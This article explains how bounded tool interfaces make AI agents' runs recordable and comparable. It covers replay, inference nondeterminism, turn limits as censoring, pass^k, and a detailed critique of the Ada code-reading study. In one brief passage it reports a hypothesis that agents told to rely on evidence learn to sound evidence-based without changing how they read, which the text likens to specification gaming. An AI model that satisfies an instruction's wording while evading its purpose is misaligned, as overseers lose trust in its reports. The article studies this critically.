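# How bounded tool interfaces make AI agents' exploration recordable and comparable

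## What a bounded tool interface fixes, and what replay can mean

In software engineering, an AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. A coding agent's tools typically let it search files, edit them and run commands. The software around the model, called the harness, holds the prompt, offers the tools, turns the model's text into tool calls, enforces limits and writes a log. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus the harness. A trajectory is the log of one run, including every call, every result and any reasoning the model wrote in between.

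Researchers want to compare trajectories, for instance between two models or two prompts. This is hard when an agent has unrestricted use of a computer, because two runs may have almost nothing in common. One remedy is a bounded tool interface, in which the designer limits the agent's actions so that every interaction with the environment is of a known type and every run must end.

### One question, two interfaces

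Requests is a widely used Python library for fetching web pages. Suppose someone asks an agent how Requests handles redirects, where a server replies that a page has moved to another address. The harness sends the model this question and a description of the tools. The model writes text that includes a tool call. The harness executes the call and appends the result to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and writes its next call. This repeats until the model answers or something stops the process.

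An agent with a free shell can type anything at a command line. In one run, it might search every file for the word "redirect", print half of a file called sessions.py, look through the commit history, and then write a ten-line script that fetches a redirecting page and prints what happened. In a second run, it might install a newer version of the library and read that instead. All of this can be good work, but each action is an arbitrary piece of code that a researcher has to interpret to tell whether the two runs looked at the same thing. The script's output also depends on a web server that may return a different response tomorrow.

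We could replace the shell with three reading tools, similar to the navigation tools that Zhuo and Liu (2026) give their code-reading agent, Ada, in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*. One returns the outline of a file, another returns a range of lines, and the third jumps from a name to its definition or its uses. These are typed tools, meaning that each has one named purpose and fixed arguments. With them, the agent outlines sessions.py, jumps to the definition of the method resolve_redirects, reads it, follows a call to the helper that decides whether login details are sent to the new address, and answers. The record is now a short list of outlines, jumps and reads, each with a file and a location, which a researcher can compare with another such list. However, the agent can no longer fetch a page to check its reading against what the library does.

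Zhuo and Liu write such an agent as

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle M, P, U, u^{*} \rangle$$

where M is the model, P the prompt, U the set of tools and u* the one tool in U whose call ends the run. The trajectory of one run is then a sequence of limited length:

$$\xi = \big( (x_0, a_0, o_1), \ldots, (x_{n-1}, a_{n-1}, o_n), x_n \big), \qquad n \le N$$

Here x_t is everything in the conversation at turn t, a_t is the call the agent makes, and o_{t+1} is the observation that comes back. In the example, x_0 holds the question, a_0 is "outline sessions.py" and o_1 is the outline. The run ends when the agent calls u* or reaches the limit of N turns. A free shell also fits this notation, as a tool whose argument can be any program. So the limit N makes the record finite, but the record is easy to compare only if U is narrow.

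### What a designer can bound

"Bounded" covers several separate decisions.

| What the designer bounds | In the redirects example | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Three reading tools, no shell | Every step is of a known kind, so researchers can count and align steps |
| Arguments | A file path and two line numbers | Two calls match or differ without anyone interpreting code |
| Size of results | At most 200 lines per read | One huge printout cannot fill the model's working context |
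| Side effects | Read-only access | Earlier calls do not alter what later calls return |
| Network | No outside connections | Results do not depend on live servers, and the agent cannot look up the answer |
| Environment state | The library frozen at one commit | The same call gets the same result next month |
| Turns | At most 50 calls | Every run ends, at a known maximum cost |
| Stopping | A special tool that submits the answer | "Finished" looks different from "crashed" or "ran out of turns" |

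A setup can bound the state without bounding the actions, as when an agent has an unrestricted shell in a frozen container. It can also bound only the actions, as when an agent has three reading tools for a repository that its developers update daily. Zhuo and Liu also require exactly one call per turn, preceded by a brief written rationale, so a turn means the same thing in every run.

Guo and colleagues divide the harness into six parts (observation, context, control, action, state, verification). The table omits one of these, context management, which determines which parts of a long history the model still sees. A harness that summarises old turns can change what the agent does next even if every tool and file stays fixed.

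### Four things called replay

The easiest kind of replay is reading the log. A researcher steps through the calls in the redirects run, perhaps in a viewer, without rerunning any of them. The log shows what the agent did and what each call returned, but not whether the repository would return the same results again.

Re-execution tests this. A program reruns the recorded calls in order in a restored copy of the environment and compares the new results with the old, without involving a model. *ControlScope* (2026), a study of how agents revise their workflows, does this for the part of a run before a chosen point. It rebuilds the workspace in isolation and checks tool names, arguments, results and final files against the record. It has to normalise file timestamps before comparing, because they change when the calls are rerun. A match means that the environment is reproducible for these calls,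 but doesn't establish whether it is reproducible for calls the agent never made.

A harness can also serve the recorded results to a new agent in place of the live system. The idea is older than language models. *Good to Go* (2026) traces it to the rr debugger and to the "cassettes" that record web traffic for software tests. But a new agent may ask for something the old one never did. If the recording holds lines 100 to 160 of a file and the new agent requests lines 90 to 150, no stored result fits, and the call is a cache miss. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that a canned list of responses is therefore insufficient and that the experiment needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls. Reading tools on a frozen repository avoid this problem because the harness can compute any answer afresh. Recordings are useful where nobody can freeze the real system,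 as with a commercial web service.

Finally, a replay can restart the model from a saved point. *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps one record for each model call and each tool call. To restart, it returns the stored responses for all earlier steps without contacting the model or the tools, and resets the files to the commit saved at that point. It then makes one real model call and runs everything after it live. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists what a faithful reconstruction of the earlier steps requires. The task, code and configuration must stay fixed, and the harness must behave the same way given the same inputs. The record must hold every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run, and the replay must check that each stored result is returned for the request that originally produced it. The model need not be deterministic, because the replay doesn't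 call it before the restart point. The steps after that point are newly generated, so a second restart may produce different ones.

Khatchadourian uses "replay" more broadly, to mean running the agent again under a stated configuration and comparing the outcome with the old records. If the model makes every decision afresh, "rerun" is the clearer word, and the outcome may well differ.

### Why a frozen environment does not freeze the model

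Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the observation at round r as

$$O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r)$$

a function of the agent's action A_r and the state of the environment E_r. If the designer holds the state still, and the tools themselves are deterministic, the same action brings the same observation. Nothing in that equation fixes the action. The action comes from the model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A different draw can produce a different call, and from then on the model is reading a different conversation.

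Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, does not make its output repeatable on ordinary servers. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent one request ("Tell me about Richard Feynman") to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

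The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and a server handles many users' requests in batches whose size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. With routines that keep the order fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a workload that took 26 seconds on the default server took 42 with the better of two deterministic versions. Evaluators who run the model on their own machines can accept that slowdown, but those who rent a model through a company's service usually don't have the option.

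Differences between identically configured runs accumulate as an agent works. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 trajectories from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues for agents to fix. The trajectories cover three models and two harnesses, with ten runs of each configuration. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread. In one pair of temperature-zero runs, the texts matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded.

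That split happened in the model's reasoning, before either run had called a tool, so freezing the environment could not have prevented it. None of the three models was at the frontier, and a stronger one might show a smaller spread, but the mechanism does not depend on the model being weak.

So reruns will differ, and how much they appear to differ depends on what the researcher compares. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 synthetic data-repair cases. All three runs reached the same final decision in 84% of cases, but produced the same sequence of tool names in only 26%. Another model, on a compliance task, repeated its tool sequence more often (92% of cases) than its decision (86%). The number of runs matters too. If an agent returns one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, all k runs agree with probability 0.9^k + 0.1^k, so the same agent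 has a 73% chance of full agreement over three runs and about 43% over eight.

### Turn limits as censoring

Suppose ten runs of the redirects task have a limit of 50 turns. Six stop by themselves, after 12, 18, 20, 25, 31 and 44 turns, and the harness stops the other four at turn 50. The average of all ten numbers is 35, which is a lower bound on the mean length because those four runs would have lasted at least 50 turns without the limit. Dropping them gives an average of 25, which is worse because it leaves out the longest runs.

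Statisticians call such observations right-censored, and medical studies have the same problem with patients who are still alive when the study ends. The median here is still exactly 37.5, halfway between 31 and 44, because fewer than half of the runs hit the limit. The figure of 35 is also exact if it is read as the average number of turns a run uses out of the first 50. This kind of average is called the restricted mean survival time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports it for episodes of at most 20 steps, along with curves that show the share of runs still going at each step.

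Treating a cut-off as censoring assumes that the cut had nothing to do with how the run was going. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues that a step limit fixed in advance most plausibly meets this assumption, and that a malformed call violates it because the agent's own output ended the run. If the prompt announces the limit, the agent can plan around it, and the limit is then part of the treatment.

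### Counting repeated success: pass^k

If runs vary this much, a single success is weak evidence of reliability. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, introduced pass^k for this purpose: the chance that all k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. For one task with n attempts and c successes, the estimate is

$$\frac{C(c,k)}{C(n,k)}$$

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Of all the ways to pick k recorded attempts, this is the share that contains only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, there are C(8,5) = 56 all-success choices out of C(10,5) = 252, so pass^5 is about 0.22. The older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, comes out at 1 on the same data, because with only two failures any five attempts must include a success.

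Another way to estimate this is to raise the observed rate to the fifth power, which gives 0.8^5, or about 0.33. This estimate is too high on average, but it avoids a practical problem with the formula with C, which gives zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark with 507 business tasks and 20 attempts at each, reports the simple power for that reason. Two papers can therefore both report "pass^k" even though their figures are not comparable.

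The average success rate also does not determine pass^k. Bjarnason and colleagues found one agent with a single-attempt success rate of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, it would succeed five times in a row on about 0.5% of tasks. The measured figure is about thirty times higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

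All of this assumes that the attempts do not affect each other. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that earlier attempts must leave the outside state unchanged for later ones. Read-only tools meet this condition directly, but an agent that can write files needs a fresh copy of the environment for each attempt.

### Realism and experimental control

Experimental control is how far everything except the factor under study stays the same between runs. Realism is how closely the tasks, environment and tools match actual use. Most of the bounds in the table increase control but reduce realism somewhat. The ten-line script from the redirects example illustrates this tradeoff, because it is probably the best evidence of how the library behaves but is also the step least likely to return the same result next month.

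Without control, a difference between two models may come from a changed web server, or from one model knowing a clever shell command. Yet developers give coding agents a shell, and much of the skill lies in running things, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. If the harness is part of the agent, as Guo and colleagues hold, then narrowing the tools also changes what the researcher is measuring. Control and realism do not always conflict, since researchers can use real code with little loss of control once it is frozen. Zhuo and Liu call their setting "wild-but-bounded" because the agent chooses its own route through real repositories but has only a few tools.

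Where the aims do collide, extra runs cannot settle the matter. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average success rate over M tasks into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{M}$$

The term τ² measures how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and σ² measures the noise from making a limited number of attempts at each task. More attempts reduce σ² but do not change τ², and they cannot correct for tasks that are unlike the work of interest. Similarly, a thousand runs with three reading tools give a precise estimate of how well an agent reads code with those tools, but not with a different set.

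## Seven reading tools in six real repositories: the Ada study

In June 2026, Zhuo and Liu published a study of 408 runs of Ada, the code-reading agent whose notation appears above. Ada explains code but never changes it, so no test suite can mark a run as passed or failed. The researchers have only the record of where the agent looked, what it wrote down and when it decided to stop.

### The tools and the reasons for them

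| Tool | Group | What the agent supplies | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_structural_overview | Navigation | A file, optionally a named block in it | Returns an outline |
| peek_code_region | Navigation | A file, a start line, optionally an end line | Returns the source lines |
| explore_code | Navigation | A position in a file, and a symbol name where needed | Returns the symbol's definition, all references to it, or the next block of code |
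| create_memory | Notes | A title, some text, optionally a confidence level | Stores the note and puts it back into later prompts |
| bookmark | Notes | A file, a line, and a question or reminder | Marks the place for later |
| get_hint_on_snippet | Help | A file, a range of lines, and what is confusing about them | Returns a short local explanation |
| stash_conclusion | Stopping | A conclusion, its scope, and a true-or-false flag, proceed_to_finalize | Stores the conclusion, and ends the run if the flag is true |

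Ada cannot edit files or run code, because Zhuo and Liu wanted the log to show how an agent reads a repository, free of side effects from the agent's own changes. They separated note-taking from navigation so that a researcher can see when the agent stops looking and commits to a belief.

None of the seven tools can search the repository for text or list a directory, both of which a working developer would expect to be able to do. The agent has to start from the repository context in its prompt and then navigate by outlines, definitions and references. This probably affects the routes it takes, since *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) found that the choice of search tool changes how coding agents move through a repository more than it changes their solutions. Ada's interface also doesn't limit the size of a read, and some runs read more than 1,000 lines in one call.

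The hint tool is the only one whose answers do not follow from the repository or the agent's own notes. Zhuo and Liu describe a hint as a clarification from the researcher in their summary of the tools, but their appendix describes a "hint generator" with instructions not to answer the full task, which sounds like a language model. If it is one, two agents that ask about the same lines may get different help, and rerunning the same calls later may also give different results. The outlines, reads and jumps should stay the same as long as the versions of the code and of the VS Code language tools that find definitions and references do not change.

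The rule of one rationale and one call per turn follows ReAct, a widely used pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. To choose the rest of the prompt, Zhuo and Liu tried three existing designs on one task with GPT-4o and kept one run of each. The run with a prompt derived from Cline, an open-source coding assistant, reached a conclusion in 28 turns. The run with a prompt in the style of GitHub Copilot took 33, and the one in the style of Trae, another coding assistant, took 58. They chose the Cline prompt partly because the other two came from collections of leaked prompts, and partly because its run was the shortest and used more kinds of tool than the Copilot run. The pilots were meant to check that runs end at all, and three single runs cannot show that one prompt makes runs shorter than another.

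The main text gives a hard limit of 100 turns for the main experiment, but an appendix gives 50. Some coached runs reached 100 turns, so the higher limit must have applied to them. The discrepancy may not matter much for the other runs, since GPT-4.1 averaged 18.8 turns without coaching, far below either limit. A limit of 50 would, however, have cut off the Trae pilot.

### Stopping as a recorded decision

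An agent in Ada ends its run by calling stash_conclusion with the flag set to true, whereas in many harnesses a run ends when the model stops calling tools. The log then records that the agent considered the task done and what it said the conclusion covers. A run that reaches the turn limit has no such entry. The agent can also call stash_conclusion with the flag set to false, which records a provisional view and lets it continue reading.

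A researcher can therefore ask questions about stopping that can't be answered from a bare log, such as how many files the agent had read when it first formed a conclusion, and whether it read more before committing to it. Commercial tools have started to record how a run ended. In an example from Anthropic's Claude Cookbook, the log of a session with a spending cap gives the stop reason as "end_turn" if the agent finishes and "budget_reached" if it hits the cap first. The stop reason shows whether the agent or the cap ended the run, but not what the agent thought it had established.

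### The 384 combinations

The main experiment crosses six repositories, four kinds of task, four models and four versions of the instructions:

$$6 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 384$$

The repositories are Requests, the web framework Flask, the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and three newer systems for building AI applications (Graphiti, Prompt Optimizer and TensorZero). They range in size from Requests, with 29 files, to TensorZero, with 438 files and almost 150,000 lines of Rust.

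| Task | What Ada must produce | Tools or actions that the task prompt recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture analysis | The main components, the architectural style and how the parts interact | Viewing structure, writing memories |
| Inference of architecturally significant requirements | Demands such as security or scalability that seem to have shaped the design, with code evidence | Following references, asking for hints |
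| Feature tracing | The full path of one named feature, such as cookie persistence in Requests | Structural overviews, bookmarks, hints |
| Risk and code-smell review | A short list of problems, each with its location | Bookmarks, reading and exploring code |

The last column is a problem for one of the study's comparisons. Zhuo and Liu report that the kind of task changes the pattern of tool use, and risk review stands out for how often the agent switches from reading to its note-taking tools. But the prompt for risk review recommended bookmarks, so the effects of the task and the suggestion are mixed together. Feature tracing is a cleaner case, because its prompt recommended "constantly" getting overviews, but the agents did more close reading than average.

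The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers turned off the built-in reasoning mode because the written rationale already served as a record of reasoning. They set the temperature to 0.2 for DeepSeek and Qwen but had to accept the provider's defaults for the two GPT models, which they ran through GitHub Copilot. Each model ran with the largest context window available to it. When a conversation outgrew that window, the editor dropped lower-priority material, usually old navigation results, by rules that the researchers did not set. The study therefore compares each model together with its service and settings.

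The tools are the same under all four versions of the instructions. The "natural" version adds nothing. "Budget pressure" tells the agent that it has about 12 turns. "Prior suppression" tells it to treat its prior knowledge of the code as weak intuition and to base its conclusions on what it has seen in the repository. The fourth version combines budget pressure and prior suppression. Separately, GPT-4.1 did each of the 24 repository-task pairs once more with a coach, which brings the total to 408 runs.

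### Five ways of summarising a run

Zhuo and Liu call their analysis methods "lenses". Each lens turns a trajectory into a simpler object that a researcher can compare with others of its kind. An invented run on the redirects question from the previous section shows how they work. OVW stands for an overview, PKR for a read, EXP for a jump, MEM for a memory and CON for a conclusion.

| Turn | Call | Label for the step from the previous call |
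|---|---|---|
| 1 | OVW sessions.py | |
| 2 | PKR sessions.py, lines 160–219 | zoom in |
| 3 | PKR sessions.py, lines 220–279 | close read |
| 4 | EXP definition of rebuild_auth | trace |
| 5 | MEM "login details dropped when host changes" | dump |
| 6 | PKR sessions.py, lines 281–310 | resume |
| 7 | PKR models.py, lines 770–799 | skim |
| 8 | CON, finalize = true | close out |

The simplest summary is a set of counts. This run has eight turns, two files and 180 lines of code, and the real records also include elapsed time and the length of each rationale. A second summary is a timeline of the run with a marker for each call, scaled so that long and short runs fit the same frame.

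The third produces the labels in the right-hand column, each of which describes a pair of neighbouring calls. A read that continues exactly where the last read stopped is a "close read", and a read in a different file is a "skim". When several rules fit a pair, the most specific one sets the label. The step from turn 5 to turn 6 fits both a rule for going from any tool to a read and a rule for going from a note-taking tool to a navigation tool, so it gets the label of the more specific rule, "resume". A whole run is then summarised by the share of pairs that have each label. Here, seven labels each have a share of one seventh, or 14%.

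These shares depend partly on run length. Nearly every finished run ends with one final conclusion, so the share of "close out" is 14% in this run but would be under 3% in a run of 40 calls. Zhuo and Liu point out this effect when they compare short, budgeted runs with long ones. The shares also depend on how the rules classify consecutive actions. If the agent had written its memory just before concluding, the rules would have counted the last step as a "cognitive streak" (two note-taking actions in a row), and the run would have had no "close out".

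A fourth summary maps which files and lines of the repository the agent read, so researchers can subtract one group of runs from another. Finally, language models give each run five scores from 0 to 1. Three models (GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7) vote on the three scores for the conclusion, and a single model gives the two scores for individual moves and notes. The judges do not see which model or condition produced a run.

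Several of the study's main findings depend on these grades. To check the grades, Zhuo and Liu had one person label 50 items for each score and compared the labels with the judges'.

| Score | What the judges assess | Correlation with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Task relevance | Whether the conclusion addresses the task | 0.608 |
| Termination calibration | Whether the agent stopped at a sensible point | 0.318 |
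| Navigation grounding | Whether evidence already seen led to each move | 0.282 |
| Synthesis grounding | Whether notes and conclusions rest on evidence from the repository or on prior familiarity | 0.077 |
| Conclusion grounding | Whether what the agent read supports the conclusion | −0.135 |

Only task relevance does well. The very poor figure for conclusion grounding somewhat overstates the problem, because judges and human were within one step of each other on 98% of items. Correlation is less informative when nearly all the labels sit on two or three neighbouring values. The human labels are also a weak standard, because the annotator spent about 67 minutes on roughly 150 items, or 27 seconds each, and checking a conclusion against a whole trajectory takes longer than that. The comparison therefore leaves the judges' accuracy on grounding unknown. Zhuo and Liu say that the two weakest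 scores should be trusted only where other lenses agree with them.

### What the models did

Two tools, reading lines and getting outlines, made up 80.1% of all calls in the main experiment, so the models are hard to tell apart by counting calls to each tool. The order of the calls distinguishes them better. GPT-4o did the most close reading, Qwen skimmed the most, and GPT-4.1's behavior was spread fairly evenly across the labels.

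The maps show that the agents left most of each repository unread and kept returning to a few central files. In Requests, these were sessions.py, the package's \_\_init\_\_.py and adapters.py. The most common move between two files in that repository, from sessions.py to adapters.py, occurred in only 14 runs (the main experiment has 64 runs on Requests). The agents mostly agreed on which files were important but took different routes between them.

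### A budget in the prompt is not a limit

With the 12-turn budget, all four models made fewer calls, opened fewer files and read fewer lines, but they cut back in different ways. GPT-4.1 shifted from close reading towards writing notes, while Qwen skimmed less and more often went from an outline straight into the code it described. Time per turn also rose, in GPT-4.1's case from about 5 seconds to over 15. Its rationales got longer too, so it may have been thinking harder about each move. But GPT-4.1's time per turn correlates only weakly with how much it wrote (r = 0.397), so some of the delay may have come from the provider's servers.

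The twelve-turn budget is only a number in the prompt. The harness shows the agent a budget status and adds reminders when half the budget, a quarter of it, three turns and one turn remain. Zhuo and Liu describe nothing that stops a run at turn 12, and the hard limit is far higher. This is a good feature of the design because runs hardly ever reach the hard limit, so almost all of the shortening must be a response to the text.

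Other systems differ in how much they tell the model about its budget and how much they enforce. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory token allowance. The model sees a running countdown and uses it to pace itself. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds a similar display for each tool, showing the calls used and remaining, and gives some advice at the start on how to use them. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents see the total and remaining budget after every turn. Every model gets the same wording, which removes one possible source of differences between them.

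An enforced limit holds whether or not the model tries to stay within it. *EET* (2026) describes a method by Gao and Peng that stops a software agent at a set number of turns and grants one extension. The first limit is the 25th percentile of the turn counts from an earlier set of tasks, and the extension raises it to the median. *CodeClash* (2025), a coding competition, enforces limits and also shows agents how much they have used. Agents get 30 turns and one dollar per round, and each tool result includes the step number and the money spent. They almost never reach the spending cap, but some models often run out of turns even though they can see the count.

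Designers also have to decide what happens at the limit. In *W&D* (2026), a research agent gets a countdown, then a message that makes it answer with whatever it has. In *AdaTurn* (2026), a system for answering questions about images, the last turn accepts only an answer, and a model that tries to call a tool instead ends the run without one. To train the model not to do this, the researchers went back to the last valid point and rewarded a final answer from there. A log that marks both forced and voluntary answers as "completed" loses the difference between them.

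A limit that is both announced and enforced changes what the agent does and cuts its record short. Separating the two effects would require runs where the limit is announced but not enforced, which Ada supplies, and runs where it is enforced but not announced.

The budget's effect on quality is harder to determine. Average task relevance stayed between 0.608 and 0.632 in all four conditions, and Zhuo and Liu conclude that unbudgeted runs contain a good deal of reading that adds little. Task relevance is their best-validated score, so the result deserves some weight, but the average includes GPT-4o, whose score started so low that it had little room to fall.

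Termination calibration fell from 0.715 to 0.633, which is about a quarter of one step if the scores are an even rescaling of the judges' four-point scale. All three judges chose the same label on only 20% of items for this score, and one was consistently harsher than the other two. Zhuo and Liu recommend relying on the mix of labels here and not on small differences between means like this one. The lower score may also reflect the agent following its instructions. An agent told to finish in about 12 turns may well stop before a judge would rate it as ready, and the judge marks it down because it has no information about the budget.

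### Telling the agent to distrust what it knows

An agent that has seen Flask many times in training can describe its architecture without opening a file. The prior-suppression instruction was meant to make such recall visible. Runs with this instruction looked much like runs without it in their counts, timelines and labelled steps. Zhuo and Liu concluded that the instruction affected what the agents wrote more than how they navigated. The agent learns to sound evidence-based but reads the same files as before, which they compare to specification gaming, where a system follows the letter of an instruction but misses its purpose.

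The story is plausible, but the scores give it little support. When agents were told to rely on evidence, their synthesis grounding score fell slightly. Taken at face value, this means their notes and conclusions relied a little more on prior knowledge, which is the opposite of what they were told to do and of learning to sound evidence-based. But the score comes from a single judge model and its correlation with the human labels is 0.077, so such a small change could easily be noise.

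Comparing types of action gives stronger evidence on prior knowledge. Requests for an outline averaged 0.464 on navigation grounding, while jumps along definitions and references averaged 0.827. An agent has to name a file to get its outline, and it can guess that Flask has an app.py before seeing anything. To follow a reference, it needs a symbol it has already seen. So the interface affects how far an agent can navigate from memory, and a designer could encourage evidence-led reading more by changing the tools than by adding a paragraph to the prompt. That is an inference from one study's scores, and nobody has tested it on Ada.

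Grounding is harder to judge for famous public code, because the agents may remember it and no instruction can remove what a model has learned. Three of the six repositories are well-known libraries and three are younger systems, so comparing grounding scores between the two groups would help show the effect of memory. However, the published table breaks the scores down only by task and model.

### The coach

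In the coached runs, a panel of judges (all running on DeepSeek-V3) assesses every turn while the run is going on. Two judges watch overall progress and signs of bias, and up to four more come in when the agent navigates, takes notes, concludes or makes an error. A coach reads their reports and chooses PASS, HINT or REJECT. If r is the normal tool result and m the coach's message, the agent receives

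$$o_{t+1} = \begin{cases} r_{t+1} & \text{if PASS} \\ r_{t+1} \oplus m & \text{if HINT or REJECT} \end{cases}$$

where ⊕ means that the harness appends the message. REJECT applies when the agent tries to finish. The run then continues.

Coaching made the runs about 2.5 times as long, from an average of 18.8 turns to 48.1. The agent visited 3.4 times as many files. Outlines rose from 3.0 to 13.7 per run and reads from 10.6 to 19.1, but jumps along references stayed near 3. The coached runs looked like uncoached ones up to the point where an uncoached run would normally have ended. After that, the agent read less closely and spent much of its time taking notes and trying to conclude.

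The coached runs are longer partly by design, since a coach that can refuse a conclusion can only lengthen a run, so we can infer little about GPT-4.1 from the extra turns alone. The interesting claim is that the extra turns did not help. Judges rated 10 of the 24 uncoached conclusions as well supported by the trajectory, compared with 3 of the 24 coached ones. If coaching made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 5% of the time by Fisher's exact test, treating the two groups as independent. The evidence for a drop is therefore moderate, and it rests on the grounding score that agreed least with the human labels.

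Zhuo and Liu attribute the drop to the cost of coordination between two reasoning systems, but it may have other causes. Longer runs fill the context window, and the editor then discards old navigation results, which makes it harder for the agent to support its conclusion. Turns with errors also rose, from 0.3 to 4.6 per run. The details of the cycle are unclear, because coached runs averaged 8.3 attempts to conclude, about 200 in all, but only 39 rejections were recorded. Uncoached runs averaged 0.5 attempts, which is odd because a run can end voluntarily only through a conclusion. Perhaps that count leaves out the final call. The study used one model and one coach, so the result is a reason for caution about this coaching scheme but doesn't establish a general limit on what outside feedback can do.

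### Do different routes lead to the same conclusion?

Zhuo and Liu conclude that different models, and even different runs of one configuration, take different paths but arrive at "comparable understanding". If this is true, evaluating agents by their final answers would miss most of the differences in their behaviour.

The first half is well supported, but the second is hard to reconcile with the scores. Average task relevance was 0.868 for Qwen and 0.174 for GPT-4o. On the original scale from 1 to 4, DeepSeek and Qwen both averaged 3.7, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.0 and GPT-4o 1.6. DeepSeek and Qwen might have converged, but GPT-4o often reached a conclusion that did not address the task, even though the judges found its conclusions well grounded (0.845). It seems to have described what it read accurately without answering the question. Its conclusions averaged only 125 words, but GPT-4.1's were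 even shorter and scored much higher for relevance.

Equal scores also would not establish that two conclusions agree, because none of the five lenses compares what the conclusions say. Two reports on the architecture of Flask can both be relevant and well supported while naming different components. The results do support a narrower claim, that changing the instructions altered the agents' routes far more than the relevance of their conclusions. Zhuo and Liu acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this stable relevance comes from shared understanding, shared memory of the training data, or tasks that allow only a few acceptable answers.

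The statement about different runs of one configuration has a more basic difficulty. The design has 384 combinations and 384 runs, which implies that each combination ran once. (The researchers have published all 408 trajectories, so anyone can check this against the files.) Write the result for repository r, task t, model m and condition c as

$$y_{rtmc} = f(r,t,m,c) + \varepsilon_{rtmc}$$

where f is what this combination would give on average and ε is the luck of one particular run. With a single run, only the sum is observable. The example that Zhuo and Liu offer of variation between runs in fact compares runs under different conditions, such as natural and prior suppression. The routes differ, but they might have differed as much between two natural runs.

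This weakens some findings more than others. Each model has 96 runs, and luck largely averages out over that many, so a gap like the one between GPT-4o and Qwen in task relevance is reliable. Small differences between conditions, and claims that rest on a few timelines or the map of one repository, could still be due to luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain in success rate takes about 9 runs of all 500 of their tasks, and a one-point gain about 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* itself goes to the opposite extreme from Ada, with 52 runs of each pairing it compares on a single task. That design measures luck well but provides no evidence about other tasks. With a fixed number of runs, a researcher can repeat each task more often only by testing fewer tasks.

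### An instrument, and how precise it is

Zhuo and Liu anticipate many of these objections. They write that Ada is "not a neutral window" onto software agents. The tasks, prompt, tools and stopping rule all determine what can appear in the record, and the results describe behaviour under this apparatus. They present Ada as an instrument for observation and do not claim to rank models. By an agent's "mindset" they mean the profile that the lenses produce, and they do not claim that it reveals hidden intentions. They also warn against applying the findings to agents that repair code. They think other researchers should adopt the method and redesign the tools and lenses for their own questions.

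This is a fair answer to complaints about scope. The study covers six repositories and one phase of software work, and its models were behind the frontier when it appeared (GPT-4o dates from 2024). Stronger models with reasoning switched on might well read code differently. The sample also leaves out models that could not follow the rules. In the pilots, GLM models produced malformed calls, called tools that did not exist and lost the required format partway through a run, so the researchers dropped them and used GLM only as a judge. This was reasonable, since a broken log cannot be coded, but the profiles therefore describe only models that can use this interface, even though trouble with an interface is also a kind of behaviour.

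Calling Ada an instrument leaves the questions about precision open, though, and if anything makes them more pressing, because a reading is hard to use without some idea of how much it would vary if taken again. Measuring that variation for Ada would be quick. An uncoached run of GPT-4.1 took 94 seconds on average, so repeating each of its 24 natural-condition runs ten times would take a little over six hours, even one after another.

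## Same capabilities, different tools: controlled comparisons of interfaces

If tools affect how an agent behaves, a profile recorded through one set of tools describes the tools as well as the model. In 2024, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues used SWE-agent, a coding agent with purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files, to make an early case that a better interface improves results even if the model stays the same. Some developers have since gone back to the plain shell. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell, and SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard for shell-only agents.

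Two finished agents usually differ in more than their interfaces, so comparing them can't show how much the interface matters. For instance, a semantic search tool lets the agent ask for code in a sentence, but it usually also comes with an index that finds code a text search would miss. If the agent does better, either change could be the reason. *The Devil Is in the Interface* separates capability, which is the information and actions available to the agent, from tool architecture, which is how the designer organises them and presents them to the model.

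### Six interfaces over one shell

The researchers built six interfaces with nearly the same capability.

| Interface | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| Shell only | A free shell |
| Typed tools | The shell, plus tools to search, view part of a file, replace a string and create a file |
| Natural-language search | The shell, plus a tool that takes a question and returns code snippets |
| Python | Blocks of Python code in place of the shell |
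| Hypothesis tracker | The shell, plus a tool to record a hypothesis and how confident the agent is in it |
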